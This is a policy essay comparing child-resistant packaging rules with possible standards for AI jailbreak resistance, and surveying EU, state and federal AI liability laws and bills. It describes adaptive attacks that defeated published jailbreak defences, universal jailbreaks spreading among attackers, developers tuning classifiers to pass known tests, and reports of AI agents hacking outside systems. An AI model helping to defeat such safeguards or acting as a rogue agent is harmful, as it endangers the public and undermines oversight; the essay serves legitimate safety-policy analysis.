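The Commission cannot require a particular design, so manufacturers can invent better caps. They may also sell one size in an ordinary package for elderly or disabled customers, if they label it clearly and supply a child-resistant version too. In its consent form for adult volunteers, the Commission says that child-resistant packaging for prescription medicines alone may have saved more than 350 children's lives since 1974. The agency is describing its own programme to people it wants to recruit, but the rule has at least lasted half a century without forcing medicines off the market.

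### Two numbers for a model

A similar rule for AI would need two numbers. One would measure attack resistance as the share of testers who, with a fixed amount of time and money, fail to get dangerous help from the model. The other would measure access as the share of lawful users who get a useful answer. A rule with only the first number would reward a model that refuses everything, which is a weakness of FAR.AI's Minimal Standard.

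SecureBio's biology tests show how the two numbers would work together. Suppose a model had to refuse 85% of dangerous requests and answer 90% of harmless ones. Based on the early November results, Claude Opus 5.5 would pass on safety but fail on access, and Grok 4.7 would do the reverse. These thresholds would be unfair as a rule because so many of SecureBio's harmless questions resemble dangerous ones. But a developer could not meet both just by making its classifier as strict or as lenient as possible.

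Several details of the packaging test would also be useful for AI. Testers could put the same harmless requests to the model with its classifiers switched off, and ignore any that it still couldn't answer. With blister packs, a child who opens one or two doses counts as a failure only if that amount could cause serious harm, but opening more than eight always counts. A test of a model could likewise ignore jailbreaks that produce nothing dangerous, as Anthropic's severity scale does. The ordinary package with a warning label resembles the programmes that give verified security professionals a less restricted model.

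The choice of panel matters as much as the threshold. Until 1995, the adult testers were aged 18 to 45, so a cap could pass even if many older people struggled to open it. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) replaced them with the panel aged 50 to 70. An AI access test that averaged over all users would have the same flaw as the original test, so its panel should include many penetration testers and biologists.

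### Why attackers are not like children

The packaging test allows one child in five to succeed after watching a demonstration. Most children still fail, because knowing how a cap works doesn't give a three-year-old the strength or coordination to open it. A jailbreak is much easier to pass on, because a novice can copy it.

The share of individual attackers who fail is therefore a poor measure of safety. If 500 attackers work independently and each has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%. The harm that follows depends on how quickly the developer notices the jailbreak and blocks it. A standard for hosted models would therefore have to limit the repair time as well as the success rate, which a standard for medicine bottles does not need to do.

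Attackers also improve. Three-year-olds are about as good at opening bottles from one year to the next, but people who jailbreak models learn from one another and can now use AI agents to help them. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks, adapting their methods to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A developer that had passed a fixed test with one of these defences would still have had very little protection.

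Testers can recruit a fairly representative group of children, but not of criminals. Safeguard failures are also more dangerous, because one person with a jailbroken model might harm thousands, while a child who opens a bottle mainly endangers himself. Tolerating a 15% failure rate would therefore make no sense for biological weapons. Testing for a much lower rate is expensive. FAR.AI used a rule of thumb that would require about 300 independent attackers to fail before anyone could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% would succeed.

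A developer can measure how often its safeguards block lawful users much more reliably than it can measure how well they resist jailbreaks. Lawful users don't usually try to defeat the measurement, and the developer can sample them from its own customers. A regulator could therefore set a maximum rate of false positives for a given profession now, with more confidence than it could set a minimum resistance to jailbreaks.

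### What Europe, California and New York require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring jailbreak resistance, but it sets no numerical standard for it. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and mitigate the systemic risks. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

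The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Those that sign its safety chapter promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes jailbreaking and hostile retraining. They must also consider how they release the model, which matters for open-weight developers. The Code therefore requires some level of resistance, not just disclosure. But each developer proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Commission has to judge whether those criteria are good enough.

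Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. xAI's Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's comparison, so it could help show what "sufficiently robust" means. A finding that a developer had broken the Act might also help an injured European prove a defect under the separate Product Liability Directive.

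California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards against them and uses outside evaluators. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Ramakrishnan quotes the statute's finding that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but this finding does not create an enforceable duty.

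The developer thus chooses the level and must then meet it. A company that promises to withstand 1,000 hours of expert attack but tests for only 10 has broken the law, while one that promises "appropriate" testing and does the same 10 hours has probably complied. Injured people can't sue under SB 53, but they could show a jury that the developer broke its own published promise, which gives a cautious lawyer another reason to keep the promise vague.

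New York's RAISE Act almost went further. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", though somebody would still have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewritten version, due to take effect in January 2027, drops the prohibition and requires developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents.

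| Rule | What it requires on resistance to jailbreaks | Who chooses the level |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing and mitigation of systemic risks | The developer, subject to the Commission's review |
| EU Code of Practice | Safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | The developer, subject to the Commission's review |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework that the developer must follow | The developer |
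| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as in California | The developer |

### What passing a standard is worth in court

If a legislature adopted a numerical standard and a developer met it, an American court would normally treat this as evidence of care but not as a complete defence. Under the Third Restatement, a product's compliance with a safety regulation is relevant to whether it is defective but does not rule out a finding that it is. Failing the standard would have a much bigger effect, because the Restatement treats a product that violates a safety regulation as defective with respect to the risks that the regulation was meant to reduce.

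*Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson* (1980) shows why courts are reluctant to treat compliance with a fixed standard as enough. A four-year-old girl in Minnesota was badly burned when her cotton pyjamas caught fire. The fabric had passed the federal flammability test, but Minnesota's highest court upheld $1 million in punitive damages against the manufacturer because there was evidence that it had known for years that the fabric was dangerous and the test inadequate. A developer that passed an official jailbreak test while its own staff were reporting a universal jailbreak it had not fixed would be in a similar position.

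Following the industry's usual practice is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios for weather reports. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but the federal appeals court in New York still held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting new equipment. By the same reasoning, an AI developer with a weak classifier could not escape liability just by showing that every other developer used one too.

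This rule frustrates companies that follow the standards. A reader of Hyperdimensional describes carmakers that follow detailed international software standards, which help them in Europe, and "then still get sued in the US". Following the standards still helps them in front of a jury, and a legislature can pass a law that gives compliance more weight. Ball notes that many states have given companies defences based on federal approval or compliance. Michigan protected the makers of federally approved drugs in this way from the mid-1990s, then repealed the protection in 2023.

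Compliance with a fixed standard probably deserves most weight when the regulator has recently examined the risk with good information. It deserves very little when the model, its safeguards or known attack methods have changed since the test.

### Ball's offer to certified developers

Ball would make certification almost a complete defence to claims over customers' misuse. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that passed would get a safe harbour, which would protect them from all tort claims over misuse by other people unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The safe harbour would not block claims under consumer protection statutes, so Virginia and Oregon could still sue over Grok. It also would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models.

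Several private regulators would compete for developers and might be lenient to attract them. Ball proposes letting the commission revoke a regulator's licence, which would remove the safe harbour from every company it had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid lax regulators, because they could lose their safe harbour if another company with the same regulator caused a disaster. The threat may not be credible, however, because there are only a few frontier developers, and a commission might hesitate to expose half the industry to lawsuits over one regulator's failure.

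The scheme disadvantages people hurt by ordinary carelessness. Suppose a certified developer accidentally weakens its classifier during a routine update, and a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital. If the mistake was careless but not grossly so, the patients would get nothing from the developer. Ball proposes no other way to compensate them, although the vaccine programme that Ball praises for delivering money efficiently pays victims from a fund.

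Ball is open to softer versions of the safe harbour. It could apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage, with no protection or only a presumption of reasonable care above it. Patients hurt in a small attack would then have no claim, even though patients with the same injuries from an enormous attack might have one. Ball also suggests using the presumption for all claims. Patients could then still sue, but the presumption might help developers little, since a negligence plaintiff already has to prove carelessness. How much it helped would depend on how much extra evidence was required to overcome it.

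In the Hyperdimensional essay, Ball describes a looser arrangement in which companies or a standards body would write best practices, and following them would in effect protect a company from liability. A start-up with a better idea could ignore the practices and rely on insurance. Ball worries that courts would gradually erode the protection, as they have eroded other limits on liability. Injured people, by contrast, worry that companies would write practices they already meet.

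A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed a similar exchange of certification for legal protection, but the legislature did not pass it that year.

### Bills that would change liability

Some state proposals would require much less than certification. Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in 2026, would protect frontier developers from liability for the largest disasters if they published safety reports and did not cause the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. A published report is a weak reason to remove a victim's claim, because a developer could accurately describe terrible safeguards.

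Texas has a narrower law, in force since January 2026, that bans certain harmful uses of AI and lets only the attorney general enforce the ban. A company has a defense if it discovered its own violation through testing, including adversarial testing. This defense at least rewards developers for looking for weaknesses. The law does not affect injured people's ordinary tort claims.

The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025 but not yet enacted, would leave courts to set the required level, because a jury would still have to decide whether a better classifier was a reasonable alternative design.

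Senators began several new efforts to regulate AI in September 2026, after reports that AI agents had hacked outside systems. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes talks among John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their proposal would create a duty to design the most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. This process would be clearer than the letter that took Fable 5 offline in June.

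The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their laws on certain risks, such as a criminal using AI to design a biological weapon. Depending on the wording, that could weaken SB 53 and the RAISE Act, or even bar some claims under state tort law. If it did both, the federal duty would need to include a right to sue, or victims would be worse off than before. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to run them.

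Josh Hawley's proposal focuses on liability. It would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would apply criminal hacking laws to both, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), which described the bill as upcoming. Later the same day, 1 October, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced it.

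Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. A developer that knows its filter stops almost nothing and releases the model anyway might be reckless, while one that forgets to switch the filter on is probably only negligent. Patients could still sue the second developer under state negligence law if Hawley's bill added a federal claim, but not if it replaced state law.

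At the hearing on these issues, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm praised the common law as "flexible and adaptable" but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes bipartisan support for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal also have a bill that would create a Department of Energy testing programme. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

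A June draft by House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat's draft would make it easier to sue developers. The White House prefers voluntary commitments, and on 29 September it announced that AI executives had signed a set of them on safety, which President Trump called "morally binding".

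| Proposal | Who would set the level | What a patient could claim after ordinary carelessness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's safe harbour | Licensed private bodies | Nothing from a certified developer | Policy proposal |
| Illinois's SB 3444 | The developer, in its published reports | Nothing for the largest disasters | Introduced in 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Courts | Compensation, if a better design was reasonable | Introduced in 2025 |
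| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Undecided | Undecided | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Courts, using a test of recklessness | Nothing under the bill itself | Reported as introduced in October 2026 |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

### Stale tests and unpredictable juries

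A company that knows the test in advance can build a product to pass it. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less while it was running. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI developer could get a misleading result with less deliberate cheating. If it trained its classifier on the public jailbreaks that a regulator used, its score would rise much faster than its resistance to new ones. The regulator could keep some of the test requests and jailbreak methods secret and change them often, but outsiders would then find it harder to check whether the test was fair.

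Fixed standards can also go out of date. The Commission took more than twenty years to change the adult panel for medicine bottles, but human hands stayed the same in that time, whereas AI safeguards can change within weeks. Grok 4.7's refusal rate in SecureBio's tests fell noticeably within a month, so a yearly audit could have certified a safeguard that weakened soon afterwards. Ball recognises that developers update their models almost weekly, and would therefore have regulators examine the company's practices as a whole rather than approve each model. This makes more sense, but it moves the standard from a number back towards a judgement about whether the company behaves responsibly.

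Courts can take account of such changes because they look at the facts of each case. If a regulator had rejected strong classifiers as too expensive in early 2025, its rule would have been out of date by 2026, but a jury could have considered the new cost figures.

The drawback of relying on courts is that they may never announce a usable rule. Ball points out that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so few set a precedent. The suit over Character.AI, for example, was settled. Ball also notes that juries sometimes award very different amounts for similar injuries. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and town governments struggling to buy insurance. Ball concedes that later reforms made the system more predictable, and that courts have the advantage of responding to real harms rather than imagined ones.

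Waiting for a court also creates a danger. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that has caused a disaster big enough to bankrupt it but has not yet lost the lawsuit. The developer may take even greater risks, because it has little left to lose and only a huge profit could save it. A regulator that can act before the judgment could stop this. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law, but for reasons like this he thinks it can't be the main protection against the most dangerous models.

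One of his suggestions for legislatures falls between a fixed number and a jury's judgement. The law could impose extra damages on a developer, and make its directors personally liable, if the developer wrongfully caused a catastrophe after leaving out a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm. The required level would rise whenever one developer improved its safeguards, without a new statute. Deciding which developers are comparable would be difficult, since a stricter classifier loses some companies much more business than others. Rivals could also agree to improve their safeguards slowly.

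Courts and regulators would both need experts, and few are available. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the outside organisations that test those companies' models, and that some may still own shares in their former employers. Testers also need the developers' permission to use the models, so a group that testified for an injured patient could lose its access. A statute could solve part of this problem by giving qualified testers a legal right to examine a model before its release, whereas a judge can order access only for a particular lawsuit, after somebody has been hurt.
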